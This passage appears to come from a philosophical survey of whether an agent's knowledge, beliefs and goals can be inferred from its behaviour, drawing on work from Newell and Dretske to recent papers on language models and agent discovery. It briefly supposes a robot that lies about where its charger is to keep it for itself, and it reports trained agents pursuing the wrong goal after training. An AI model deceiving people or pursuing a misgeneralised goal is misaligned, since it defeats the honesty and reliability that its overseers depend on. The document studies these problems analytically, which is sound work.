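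### When the agent may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer about an agent without assuming that it chooses well. They wrote about people, but their argument applies to agents in general. They assumed that the observer cannot look inside the agent but has complete knowledge of the environment and of the agent's policy, meaning what it does in every state.

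They treated the agent's policy as the output of a *planner* applied to a *reward*. The reward gives a number to each action in each state, and the planner is any function that turns rewards into policies. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and false beliefs. A planner-reward pair is compatible with the agent if applying the planner to the reward produces the agent's policy.

Any reward at all belongs to some compatible pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy regardless. Suppose the door robot goes to the charger whenever its battery is low. All of these pairs fit:

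| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses well | Positive for charging | The robot wants to charge and succeeds |
| Ignores the reward | Zero for everything | It wants nothing and acts from fixed habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else | It dislikes everything it does and always picks the worst |
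| Reverses the reward, then chooses well | Negative for charging | It wants to avoid charging and gets it wrong every time |

Armstrong and Mindermann called the middle three pairs degenerate. The pair that rewards the robot for whatever it does closely resembles the utility table that Newell rejected as abandoning the enterprise.

Watching the robot for longer can't distinguish the pairs, since the observer already knows everything it will do. This ambiguity is worse than the one already known from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. If an agent chooses perfectly, observing it in enough different environments will reveal its reward, up to changes of scale that don't affect what it should do, but this isn't guaranteed when its planner is unknown. The practical consequences could be serious for an assistant that tries to serve the agent's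 goals. Whatever the assistant does, some reward fits the agent's behaviour and makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs, though we would normally dismiss them as far-fetched on that basis. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something.

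Their proof first shows that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a few extra instructions are enough to run the planner on the reward and get the policy. It then shows that degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because they can be built from it with a few extra instructions, such as "ignore the reward and do this". If the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long and each conversion adds at most 200 bits, then every compatible pair takes at least 999,800 bits and a degenerate one takes at most 1,000,200. Preferring simple pairs therefore can't exclude the degenerate one, which is at most 400 bits longer than the simplest compatible pair.

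If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, so does the reversed pair, which puts a minus sign in front of each and needs only a few more instructions. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether the robot wants to charge or wants to avoid charging.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that a *reasonable* account of a person would be more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify where the person is irrational. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of the effect for each product. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes contradict their own earlier judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledged that this part of their argument is a conjecture.

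They acknowledged a second weakness, which is that program length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and all the others are enormously long. They replied that the conversions are short in any reasonable language, though "reasonable" has no settled definition.

Another reply applies to simple machines. The shortest description of the door robot's policy for a large building may be a route-finder applied to the goal of charging. The shortest program for the "fixed habit" account would then use the route-finder and the goal to compute the policy, and end by labelling it a habit. An observer who found that program would have good reason to prefer the sensible account. But this reply requires looking at how the program works, and Kolmogorov complexity measures only its length. It also doesn't help with a person whose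 biases can't be described by a short planner.

The result is also a problem for Dennett's test. If a policy can be compressed at all, the "fixed habit" account is also much shorter than a full list of what the robot does, so by that test it describes a real pattern too. Passing the test shows that there is order in the behaviour, but not how to divide that order into a goal and a way of choosing.

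In 1993 Michael Fehling worried that knowledge-level models are indeterminate, and Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs show how bad this could be. Newell might have replied that an architecture such as Soar removes some of the indeterminacy by fixing how the agent retrieves knowledge and chooses, so that the modeller can't invent a new planner for each observation. That would help, but to write a working program the modeller must also decide many details that the behaviour doesn't settle. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) lists "irrelevant specification" among the problems that Newell's approach doesn't adequately address.

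People still judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They called these normative assumptions and argued that nobody can learn them from observation alone, but were hopeful that a few would be enough. One proposal starts with a planner that usually picks better actions but makes random errors, then adjusts it to fit the agent's systematic mistakes. A program by Evans and colleagues, which inferred a walker's taste for doughnuts, also started with assumptions about which biases were likely.

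### Recovering what an agent has learned about its world

More can be inferred from behaviour if we can give the agent its goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at a rich enough set of goals, an observer can recover a model of how its environment works from its policy. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a world model and a policy. Richens and colleagues instead derived the world model from the policy and the goals.

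They assumed an environment with finitely many states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, at least two actions, and a route from every state to every other. The agent can see the current state and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and each sub-goal is to bring about certain states or actions immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also let the agent complete either one sequence or another.

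They also assumed that the agent is competent, meaning that for every such goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any agent could achieve. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time.

The theorem says that if P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the observer can estimate it from the policy with an error of at most

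√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose the catch on door A sticks, so a push opens the door with probability 0.8. If δ is 0.1 and the robot can handle sequences of 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.06. With 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most about 0.006.

A simple example shows how the proof works. We ask a perfectly competent robot to push door A ten times and let it choose whether to make the door open at most r times or more than r times. We word the task so that the robot's first action commits it to one target. If the door opens on 80 per cent of pushes, the robot should choose "more than 7" when r is 7, which has a probability of 0.68, and "at most 8" when r is 8, which has a probability of 0.62. If we see it switch between these two values of r, we can infer that the door opens on between about 74 and 84 per cent of pushes, and more pushes would narrow the range. The robot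 couldn't have chosen well at every r without somehow taking the probability into account, even though we never asked for it.

Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is only good at goals it must reach with its very next action. Such a robot needs to know which door is most likely to open, but it would make the same choice whether the probability was 0.8 or 0.9. For other agents, the bound can still be too loose to be useful for rare events. If a push breaks the catch once in a thousand times, then with 101 sub-goals and δ at 0.1 the error could be nearly 0.005, about five times the probability, so a competent robot might never have learned that the catch can break.

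The method can also work when its assumptions fail. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to settings that the original proof left out, including those where the agent can't see everything.

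The theorem doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it uses more information about behaviour. They considered one policy with an unknown reward, whereas Richens and colleagues considered how behaviour changes when the goal changes. A robot that ignores its reward will do the same thing whatever we ask, so it can't be competent at many different goals. The reversed account, in which the robot inverts every instruction and then chooses the worst option, is still possible, but it doesn't change what we infer about the door.

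Richens and colleagues say they make no rationality assumptions, by which they mean axioms like Savage's. They do assume competence, and an agent that succeeds at many difficult goals must have reliable information and use it well. An agent with excellent information and a poor planner may fail the competence condition, and the method may then miss much of what it knows, as they acknowledge. They prefer to assume competence because it can be measured. Even an experimenter who knows nothing about the environment can put a limit on δ, because a robot that succeeds half the time can't fall short of the best possible agent by more than half.

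The observer also recovers a model of the actual world, not necessarily of the world as the agent takes it to be. This is an advantage over representation theorems like Savage's, which may fit credences and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. But it means that the theorem doesn't apply to the robot with the wrong map. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for such cases. If we assume that the agent has its own model and chooses nearly as well as possible by that model's standards, the same procedure recovers the agent's model, whether or not it is accurate. We could then find out that the robot thinks the charger is behind B, but only by first assuming that it has such a model and plans well with it.

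They say the theorem doesn't show how the agent uses its model or justify deeper claims about what the agent knows. The policy contains the information in the sense that someone who had the whole policy could calculate the information from it. A robot might make all the right choices about door A without having a separate record of how often the door opens.

### Which assumption settles which ambiguity?

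| What behaviour leaves open | An assumption that settles it | Can behaviour confirm the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot thinks A more likely or values charging there more | Charging is worth the same in either room | No, unless the robot can influence where the charger is |
| The same | We know its credence in some related event, and it cares about that event only because of the charger | Only that the two are related |
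| Whether it pursues charging well or avoids charging badly | Its planner is better than chance | No |
| What it has learned about its environment | It succeeds at many long tasks that we set | Yes |
| What it wrongly believes about its environment | It has a model and plans well by that model | Not fully, because errors in the model and in the planning can look alike |

Only the fourth of these assumptions can be checked by observation. It concerns how often the agent succeeds at goals that somebody else has specified, not the agent's mind. This is easier to test with an artificial agent than with a person, because an engineer can give a robot thousands of different tasks and return it to the same starting state before each one. Someone who finds an unfamiliar robot opening doors in a corridor can't run these tests and has to rely on assumptions about what goals robots usually have.

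An engineer may also be able to inspect the robot's internals. If the planner reads probabilities from a separate file, and the relevant entry is 0.8, that is a reason to prefer the account on which the robot's credence is 0.8 and charging is worth 1 in either room, even though the account with a credence of 0.5 predicts every choice equally well.

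## Can knowledge be defined without reference to goals?

Engineers who design computer networks often discuss what a machine knows without referring to its goals. For example, they might argue that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that its packet has arrived and can delete its copy. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) observed that designers relied on arguments like this but left knowledge out of their formal proofs. Halpern and Moses proposed a definition of knowledge precise enough to use in such proofs.

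They considered systems of several processors that communicate by sending messages. A situation (they call it a point) is one moment in one possible run of the whole system. In each situation a processor has a view, which might be everything that has happened to it so far or only the current contents of its memory. The processor knows a fact if that fact is true in every possible situation in which its view would be the same. If S is the set of possible situations and v(s) is the processor's view in situation s, then

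Kφ is true in s if and only if φ is true in every s′ in S such that v(s′) = v(s),

where Kφ means that the processor knows φ. If the network can deliver an acknowledgement only after the packet has arrived, then a sender with an acknowledgement knows that the packet has arrived, because in no possible situation does it have the one without the other. Nothing in the formula refers to a goal or an action.

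### Four sensors

Suppose the door robot has a sensor that writes "A" or "B" in a memory cell, and the robot's whole view is the contents of that cell. The robot's knowledge then depends on which combinations of charger and letter can occur.

| Situation | Reliable sensor | Faulty sensor | Reversed sensor | Stuck sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger behind A, cell contains "A" | Possible | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
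| Charger behind A, cell contains "B" | Impossible | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |
| Charger behind B, cell contains "A" | Impossible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Charger behind B, cell contains "B" | Possible | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |

With the reliable sensor, the cell can contain "A" only when the charger is behind A, so a robot with an "A" in its cell knows where the charger is. The faulty sensor sometimes writes "A" when the charger is behind B. A robot with this sensor and an "A" in its cell doesn't know where the charger is, even if the letter is right and the fault occurs only once in a million readings. But if the cell contains "B", the robot does know, because the sensor never writes "B" by mistake.

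The robot with the stuck sensor knows only what is true in every possible situation, for example, that the charger is behind one of the two doors. Halpern and Moses point out that even a processor whose view never changes has this kind of knowledge.

The strangest case is the reversed sensor, which writes "B" only when the charger is behind A. By Halpern and Moses's definition, a robot with "B" in its cell knows that the charger is behind A, even if it makes no use of that knowledge. If its planner treats "B" as meaning that the charger is behind B, the robot will open door B and never charge. Newell's observer, trying to predict what a robot that wants to charge will do, would then say it thinks the charger is behind B.

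Knowledge of this kind can still explain what agents are able to do. Halpern and Moses apply it to two generals on separate hills who will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too, and the enemy may capture their messengers. General A proposes an attack at dawn. When the message arrives, B knows of the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows. B sends an acknowledgement but doesn't know whether it arrives. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, in which both know of the attack, both know that both know, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that if the generals would not attack without any messages, no set of rules for exchanging messages can guarantee a joint attack, even when every messenger gets through. Knowledge is defined here without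 reference to the generals' goal, although that goal determines what they need to know.

### Machines that store no sentences

The usual view in AI was that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact, or can derive one from the sentences it stores. *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasted this with a "situated-automata" approach, which analyses knowledge as a relation between the states of a machine and its environment over time. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) argued that knowledge defined this way can obey the standard logic of knowledge even if the machine stores no formulas.

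A later report, *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990), defines the information in a memory location as everything that must be true whenever the location has its current value. In one example, a location holds two numbers, and the first shows whether the second is valid. The value [1, 14] means that Fred is at least 14 years old, and [0, 14] means nothing. To combine two valid entries, the machine keeps the larger number. If the designer supplies the fact that 18-year-olds can vote, a compiler can work out that another location should switch on when Fred's number reaches 18. The finished machine tracks whether Fred can vote, but it stores no sentence about voting and makes no inferences while it runs, because the compiler made them beforehand.

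This approach suits machines like Herbert, Brooks's can-collecting robot. Herbert had no module that stored the belief "there is a can here", but if its wheels stopped only in front of cans, the stopped wheels carried that information. In *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023) report Brian Smith's contrasting hypothesis that any intelligent machine will contain structures that we naturally read as statements of what it knows, and that these structures help cause its behaviour. Delgrande and colleagues think a general theory of intelligence will need such structures, but they accept that the question is open.

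Rosenschein and Kaelbling also derived goals from information. On their definition, a machine with a single overall goal N has a further goal P exactly when it has the information that P implies N. All goals except N therefore depend on information, which they define without reference to goals.

### Information that causes a belief

The robot with the reversed sensor has information that it doesn't act on. The philosopher Fred Dretske had an answer to such cases in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), where he defined knowledge by information and belief together. On his account, a signal carries the information that p if the probability of p is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and would be less than 1 without the signal. The receiver knows that p if the information that p causes or sustains its belief that p. (The words "already knows" look circular, but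 Dretske thought that one could trace earlier knowledge back in the same way, to information that didn't depend on knowing anything else.)

In the reversed robot, the letter "B" carries the information that the charger is behind A but makes the robot believe the charger is behind B, so the robot doesn't know where the charger is. The robot whose start-up routine filled in its map at random doesn't know either, because a random entry carries no information about the charger. A robot that mistakes a vending machine for the charger also lacks this knowledge, even if the real charger is hidden behind the machine, because its camera would have produced the same image with no charger there. Most epistemologists want these verdicts. Dretske reaches them by requiring the right connection between a belief and the fact it is about, which is much of what Newell's definition lacked.

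Requiring a probability of exactly 1 seems too strict, but lower thresholds create other problems. If 0.95 were enough for knowledge, a robot might know each of ten independent facts even though the probability that all ten were true was only about 0.6. Rosenschein and Michal Irani found a related problem when they extended situated-automata theory to imperfect correlations, as Rosenschein and Kaelbling report. Something may be very likely given the state of one component but very unlikely given the states of the others. Suppose the two doors are equally likely at first. A sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time indicates A, and an independent sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time indicates B. The first reading alone makes A 90 per cent likely, but the two together make it only about 8 per cent likely. The designer therefore can no longer determine what the whole system knows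 by working out what each part knows and combining the results.

Dretske's account avoids goals only if we can say what a belief is without them. In 1981 he required a belief to help control what the system does. To allow for false beliefs, he suggested that an internal state acquires its content while the system is learning to respond to the relevant information, and can later occur without that information. Jerry Fodor objected that there is no principled way to say when the learning ends. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gave rewards a larger role. An internal state comes to control a movement because the movement brought a reward when the state indicated the right conditions, and what counts as a reward depends on what the animal wants or needs. On this view, goals help determine what a creature believes. They still don't determine whether a belief with a given content is connected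 to the facts or true only by luck.

### The costs of leaving goals out

Halpern and Moses say that an agent knows a fact if it is true in every situation in which the agent's view is the same. The actual situation is one of these, so an agent cannot know something false. Philosophers also require knowledge to be true. But to explain why a misinformed robot opens the wrong door, we need beliefs that can be false.

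Halpern and Moses describe a weaker scheme, in which we assign each processor a set of statements that it "believes". The statements may be false, but a processor with the same history must always have the same set. This scheme doesn't mention goals either, but it is so permissive that we could say the robot believes any statement we like whenever its cell contains "A". We might instead say that the robot believes whatever is true in all the *normal* situations that match its view. The robot with the faulty sensor would then believe that the charger is behind A whenever its cell contains "A", and would sometimes be wrong. But somebody has to decide what is normal. If "normal" means "usual", a sensor that fails most of the time is working normally when it fails. If it means "as the designer intended", the definition of belief depends on the designer's goals, though not on the robot's.

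A second problem is logical closure. Newell accepted closure as an approximation, but here it follows from the definition, because anything implied by facts that hold in all the matching situations also holds in all of them. Suppose the code for door A is the smaller prime factor of a very long number in the robot's memory. By this definition, the robot knows the code, although computing it might take centuries. Whenever the robot doesn't know something, it also knows that it doesn't, because its ignorance is a fact in every situation that matches its view. Even the robot with the stuck sensor knows that it doesn't know where the charger is.

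Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, replied that such consequences are controversial for human knowledge but not for their notion of knowledge. They called their notion external, meaning that a designer uses it to reason about a system, and the system itself can't answer questions based on it. This is a good defence of the definition as a tool, but in making it they concede that most people mean something else by "know". Halpern and Moses likewise say that we often have to take a processor's computing power into account if we want its knowledge to match what it can do.

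Halpern and Moses's definition also gives knowledge to very simple things. McCarthy's thermostat, if it works, knows whether the room is too cold, and so does the strip of metal inside it. A tree that adds exactly one ring each year knows how old it is. McCarthy denied beliefs to stones because he thought ascribing beliefs to them explains nothing. Halpern and Moses's definition has no such test, because it doesn't depend on what the knowledge does.

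Perhaps the most serious drawback is that somebody has to choose the set of possible situations. A robot looking at the real charger knows it is there if we leave out the world in which a vending machine has replaced the charger, but not if we include that world. Network designers can settle such questions by stating which failures a system must tolerate. Dretske's answer to the same problem was that a voltmeter carries information about the voltage as long as its failure isn't a relevant possibility. But whether a possibility is relevant may depend on how much is at stake. A hospital might have to consider sensor faults that a toymaker can ignore, and then what counts as knowledge depends partly on the interests of whoever ascribes it.

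Even modest assumptions affect which states of knowledge are possible. Fagin and colleagues consider two robots, Alice and Bob. Alice can't tell whether some fact p is true, but she is certain that Bob knows p if it is true, and that if it is false, he doesn't know that it is. If p is about the weather, Alice can't be in this position, at least if both robots remember everything and nothing disturbs their messages. If p were false, Bob could tell her that he didn't know p, and she would conclude that it was false. The two would then have learned by talking something that neither had any information about. That can't happen, so p must be true, and Alice could work this out, which contradicts the assumption that she can't tell. But she can be in this position if p is the fact that the line between them is working. Suppose she sends Bob "Hello". If it arrives, he knows that the line works. If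 the line is down, he can't tell whether it has failed or Alice hasn't sent anything. Alice doesn't know whether her message arrived, so she can't tell whether p is true, but she is certain of what Bob knows in each case.

### Knowledge as what a system can be told and asked

In 1984 the AI researcher Hector Levesque offered a definition based on answers to questions. His paper "Foundations of a Functional Approach to Knowledge Representation" describes a knowledge base, a program's store of information about some subject, by two operations called TELL and ASK. We can picture the knowledge base as a set of possible worlds, which at first includes all of them. Telling it a sentence removes the worlds in which that sentence is false. Asking it whether a sentence is true returns "yes" if the sentence is true in every remaining world.

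If we tell the robot's knowledge base that the charger is behind door A, B or C, and then that it isn't behind C, two possibilities remain. The knowledge base will answer "yes" if asked whether the charger is behind A or B, but not if asked whether it is behind A. Levesque's language also allowed questions about the knowledge base itself, such as whether there is a charger but the knowledge base doesn't know which door it is behind. A program that stores a list of sentences and one that stores a floor plan have the same knowledge if they give the same answers after being told the same things. This is very close to Newell's separation of knowledge from its representation.

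Delgrande and colleagues still describe a knowledge base as representing what an agent knows about a subject without specifying what the information will be used for. For example, a doctor could use a database of patients and their allergies to choose a drug, and a manager could use it to order supplies. A knowledge base may also contain an agent's goals and preferences, but only as further information.

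Levesque's account defines the content of knowledge and the logical relations between its parts, but it doesn't require that content to be true or supported by evidence. TELL accepts both true and false statements, and the random start-up routine can use it to add the statement that the charger is behind A just as well as a camera can. If both a statement and its negation are added, no world is consistent with the knowledge base, so every query returns "yes".

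Answering questions probably doesn't require a database to have a goal. Its replies are outputs of a procedure, and it is the people who built it who want them to be correct. However, someone still has to identify which outputs mean "yes". If an engineer swaps the wires to the "yes" and "no" lamps, we could say that the machine now believes the opposite of what it did before, or that it has the same beliefs and reports them wrongly. We prefer the second description because we assume its inner workings are supposed to produce true reports of its contents.

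The problem is worse for an agent with aims of its own. A robot that wants to keep the charger to itself may say "behind B" when its map shows the charger behind A. To use ASK on this robot, we must first know that it is trying to answer honestly, or find a way to read the map directly. So Levesque's definition does not require goals, but someone who applies it to a talking agent from the outside usually has to assume that the agent is trying to answer honestly. Because this assumed goal is the same for every question, they have much less room for adjustment than Newell's observer.

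### Five definitions for language models

Philosophers usually begin with belief and ask what turns it into knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. It counts a model as believing a statement if the model's confidence in that statement is high compared with the alternatives.

| Philosopher whose view they adapt | What a model must do to know p | What this supplies |
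|---|---|---|
| Crispin Sartwell | Believe p, which must be true, believe everything that follows from p, and believe nothing that implies p is false | Truth and coherence |
| Robert Nozick | Believe p, which must be true, with some justification that people can at least partly interpret | Truth and justification |
| Timothy Williamson | Have p in its "knowledge bank" | Neither truth nor evidence, as adapted |
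| Linda Zagzebski | Believe p, which must be true, from a cause that aims only at truth | Truth and a suitable origin |
| J. L. Austin | Probably meet Sartwell's conditions for p and for the relevant statements that follow from it | Probable truth and usefulness in prediction |

Some of the labels fit badly. Nozick replaced justification with a requirement that beliefs track the truth, meaning that the agent would not have believed p if p had been false. That requirement is close to Dretske's, and the robot with the random map fails it. Williamson held that only truths can be known, but the "knowledge bank" can contain falsehoods.

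To show how the definitions differ, Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, about whether platypuses are mammals. It answered that they are, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't, which implies that platypuses aren't mammals. The researchers concluded that the model fails their adapted version of Sartwell's definition but meets Nozick's, because it could give a correct step-by-step explanation. It also meets Austin's, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right in most cases.

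The failure is debatable, since people who say that mammals don't lay eggs often mean only that mammals typically don't. But the example shows how this definition differs from Halpern and Moses's on logical closure. Their processor automatically knows every consequence of what it knows, whereas under this definition a language model that misses one consequence of p does not count as knowing p. Since p has endlessly many consequences, testers can only check a sample.

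Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Zagzebski's definition, which refers to intellectual virtue, had the most support, from 62 per cent of the philosophers and 57 per cent of the computer scientists. Nozick's had support from 47 per cent of the philosophers and 57 per cent of the computer scientists, while 84 per cent of the philosophers rejected Williamson's. When asked whether language models know anything, 54 per cent of the philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes, but the computer scientists were split, with 31 per cent saying no and 34 per cent yes. The respondents were volunteers and saw each definition as a single informal sentence, so these figures are only a rough guide to what either profession thinks.

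The most popular definition refers to a goal most clearly, because a virtuous believer must aim at the truth. This dependence on goals is much weaker than Newell's, since every knower has this goal, whatever else they want. The dependence may also be avoidable, because Ernest Sosa counts a quality as an intellectual virtue if it tends to produce more truth than error, and a good camera does that without wanting anything. Austin's definition might also involve goals if "relevant" means relevant to some task, but Fierro and colleagues also allow it to mean relevant to p.

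Justification is harder to adapt. Fierro and colleagues suggest that a model's belief that p might be justified if someone can trace it to training data that states p, or if the model can derive p by sound reasoning. But an engineer could trace every step by which the start-up routine wrote "charger behind A" and find that the robot had no reason to believe it, so being able to trace how a belief arose isn't enough. A correct explanation from the model isn't enough either, because the model may have reached its answer in some other way. We need to know whether the belief rests on evidence that supports it, and judging that requires a standard for how an agent ought to respond to evidence. Such a standard needn't mention what the agent wants, but it is a standard of rationality.

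## Can goals and rationality be defined without reference to knowledge?

A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship seems to have a goal, though few people would say it knows anything. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used machines like this to define purpose by how a system behaves, leaving out its internal structure. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

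"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as contact with a ship. Negative feedback makes this more than a way of describing the system, because the gap between the system's current state and the goal controls what it does next. A robot that turns left whenever its charger's beacon is to its left works this way. A clock doesn't, because its hands aren't moving towards any final position, and neither does a gun, because it can't correct its shot.

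Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purposeful behaviour requires "signals from the goal" at some time. These signals need only vary with the remaining error, so the definition uses information but not belief. When the goal is missing, however, we seem to need belief to say what the goal is. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that a cat may crouch in front of an empty mousehole. It is surely waiting for a mouse, though no mouse is sending it signals. Likewise, a robot may drive to an empty room because its map wrongly shows a charger there. We can call charging its goal only if we also say it is going where it thinks the charger is.

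### The ball in the bowl

Later philosophers, including R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, put more weight on a system's ability to reach the same end from many starting points and despite disturbances. In 2020, Alex Flint proposed a similar criterion for what he called an optimising system, a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. This criterion doesn't involve signals or beliefs, but it seems to include too much. Hardly anybody thinks that a ball in a bowl is trying to reach the bottom, yet it ends up there wherever in the bowl it is released, and it rolls back if someone pushes it up the side.

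One reply is that the ball doesn't supply its own energy. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted only active behaviour as purposeful, meaning that the system itself supplies the energy. This excludes the ball, but they also classed a bird's soaring as passive, so a bird that soars home to its nest would have no purpose. The requirement also doesn't exclude a torch that someone leaves on, which uses its own energy and always ends up with a flat battery, whatever charge it started with.

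Nagel replied that the parts of a goal-directed system must be able to vary independently. The ball's position in the bowl fixes the force on it, so the two can't vary independently. But a furnace could run in a room that is already too warm, and the thermostat explains why it usually doesn't. This seems a better reply, although it depends on which variations we allow. If we also consider bowls of other shapes, the ball's position no longer fixes the force on it.

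William James suggested another difference in 1890. Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press against a card placed in between, whereas Romeo looks for a way over the wall that separates him from Juliet. A ball, like the filings, will settle in a dent halfway down the bowl. A robot that reverses out of a dead end and takes a longer route is more like Romeo. It may be following a simple rule for getting round walls, but if it picks the right detour in building after building, the obvious explanation is that it has information about routes. So the more demanding we make the criterion, the more likely anything that satisfies it is to have knowledge, even though the criterion doesn't mention knowledge.

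### Goals from selection and training

Goals can also be defined by why a system behaves as it does. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a system does something for the sake of a result if doing it tends to produce that result and the system does it because of that tendency. The ball fails this test because it would roll downhill no matter where that took it. Hearts pass because they exist today partly because they pumped blood in the past. A trained robot also passes if its training strengthened whatever led it to the charger.

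This definition doesn't mention beliefs, and natural selection has no beliefs. But if a freak accident assembled an exact duplicate of the robot from scrap, the duplicate would find chargers equally well and yet, oddly, have no goals under this definition, because it would have no history.

A more practical problem is that the same history can fit several goals. Suppose a robot was trained in a building where the charger was always behind a green door, so going to green doors and going to chargers earned the same rewards. In a new building with the charger behind a red door, the robot goes to the green one. Its trainers selected it for charging, but it now seems to pursue green doors. Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a real case in 2022. They trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it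 to the end.

A similar problem arises with frogs, which snap at small dark pellets as well as flies. Philosophers still disagree about whether evolution gave them the goal of catching flies or of catching small dark things. We could also say that the robot does want to charge but believes that chargers are behind green doors. Its history doesn't determine which of these descriptions is right. We would have to find out what the robot does when it learns that the room behind the green door is empty, so we need some account of how information changes its behaviour.

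### Agent or device?

Three groups of researchers have turned the idea of a goal into something that can be calculated. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, started from Dennett's stances and asked how probable it is that a system is an agent, given what it has done. They describe a *device* by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by a function that it tries to maximise. If both descriptions are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' theorem gives

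P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same for devices. If G is 0.003 and D is 0.001, the system is an agent with probability 0.75.

The test case was a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. An agent had one of the balloons as its goal and usually took a shortest route to it, with some errors.

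| What the triangle did | Odds, from the reported likelihoods |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 200 million to one |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent, by about 940 to one |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent, by nearly 100,000 to one |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, by about 12 to one |

The balloon on the clumsy trip was hard to reach, so that trip is better evidence of a goal than the direct one. In another trial the triangle started towards one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would have classed the triangle as a device, but Orseau and colleagues also allowed for occasional changes, which made the agent description clearly the better one.

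Knowledge is a fairly obvious part of the agent hypothesis. To predict what an agent would do, the observer must calculate the best action from each position, and in these experiments the calculation used the true layout of the maze. A triangle with a false map might head straight into a dead end and look like a device. The general version of the theory lets an agent be uncertain about its environment and learn about it, but this requires giving the agent beliefs.

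### Would it act differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that a comparison of this kind considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops the flow very well, so it might count as an agent, even though it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. They proposed that an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects.

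In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose that the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. The two figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left.

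Their procedure for finding agents uses experiments of this kind:

1. Change how one part of the world works, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the system adopts a different rule for acting.
2. Disconnect the system's actions from their effects and make the same change. If the system still responds, it wasn't responding for the sake of those effects.
3. Reconnect the actions, disconnect the changed part from everything it affects, and try again. If the system still responds, it values that part for its own sake. If it stops, that part was only a means to something else.

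The mouse should stop caring how slippery the ice is once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. We can infer that it values its position only as a means of getting the cheese. The procedure is therefore more informative than the criterion of reaching the same goal from many starting points.

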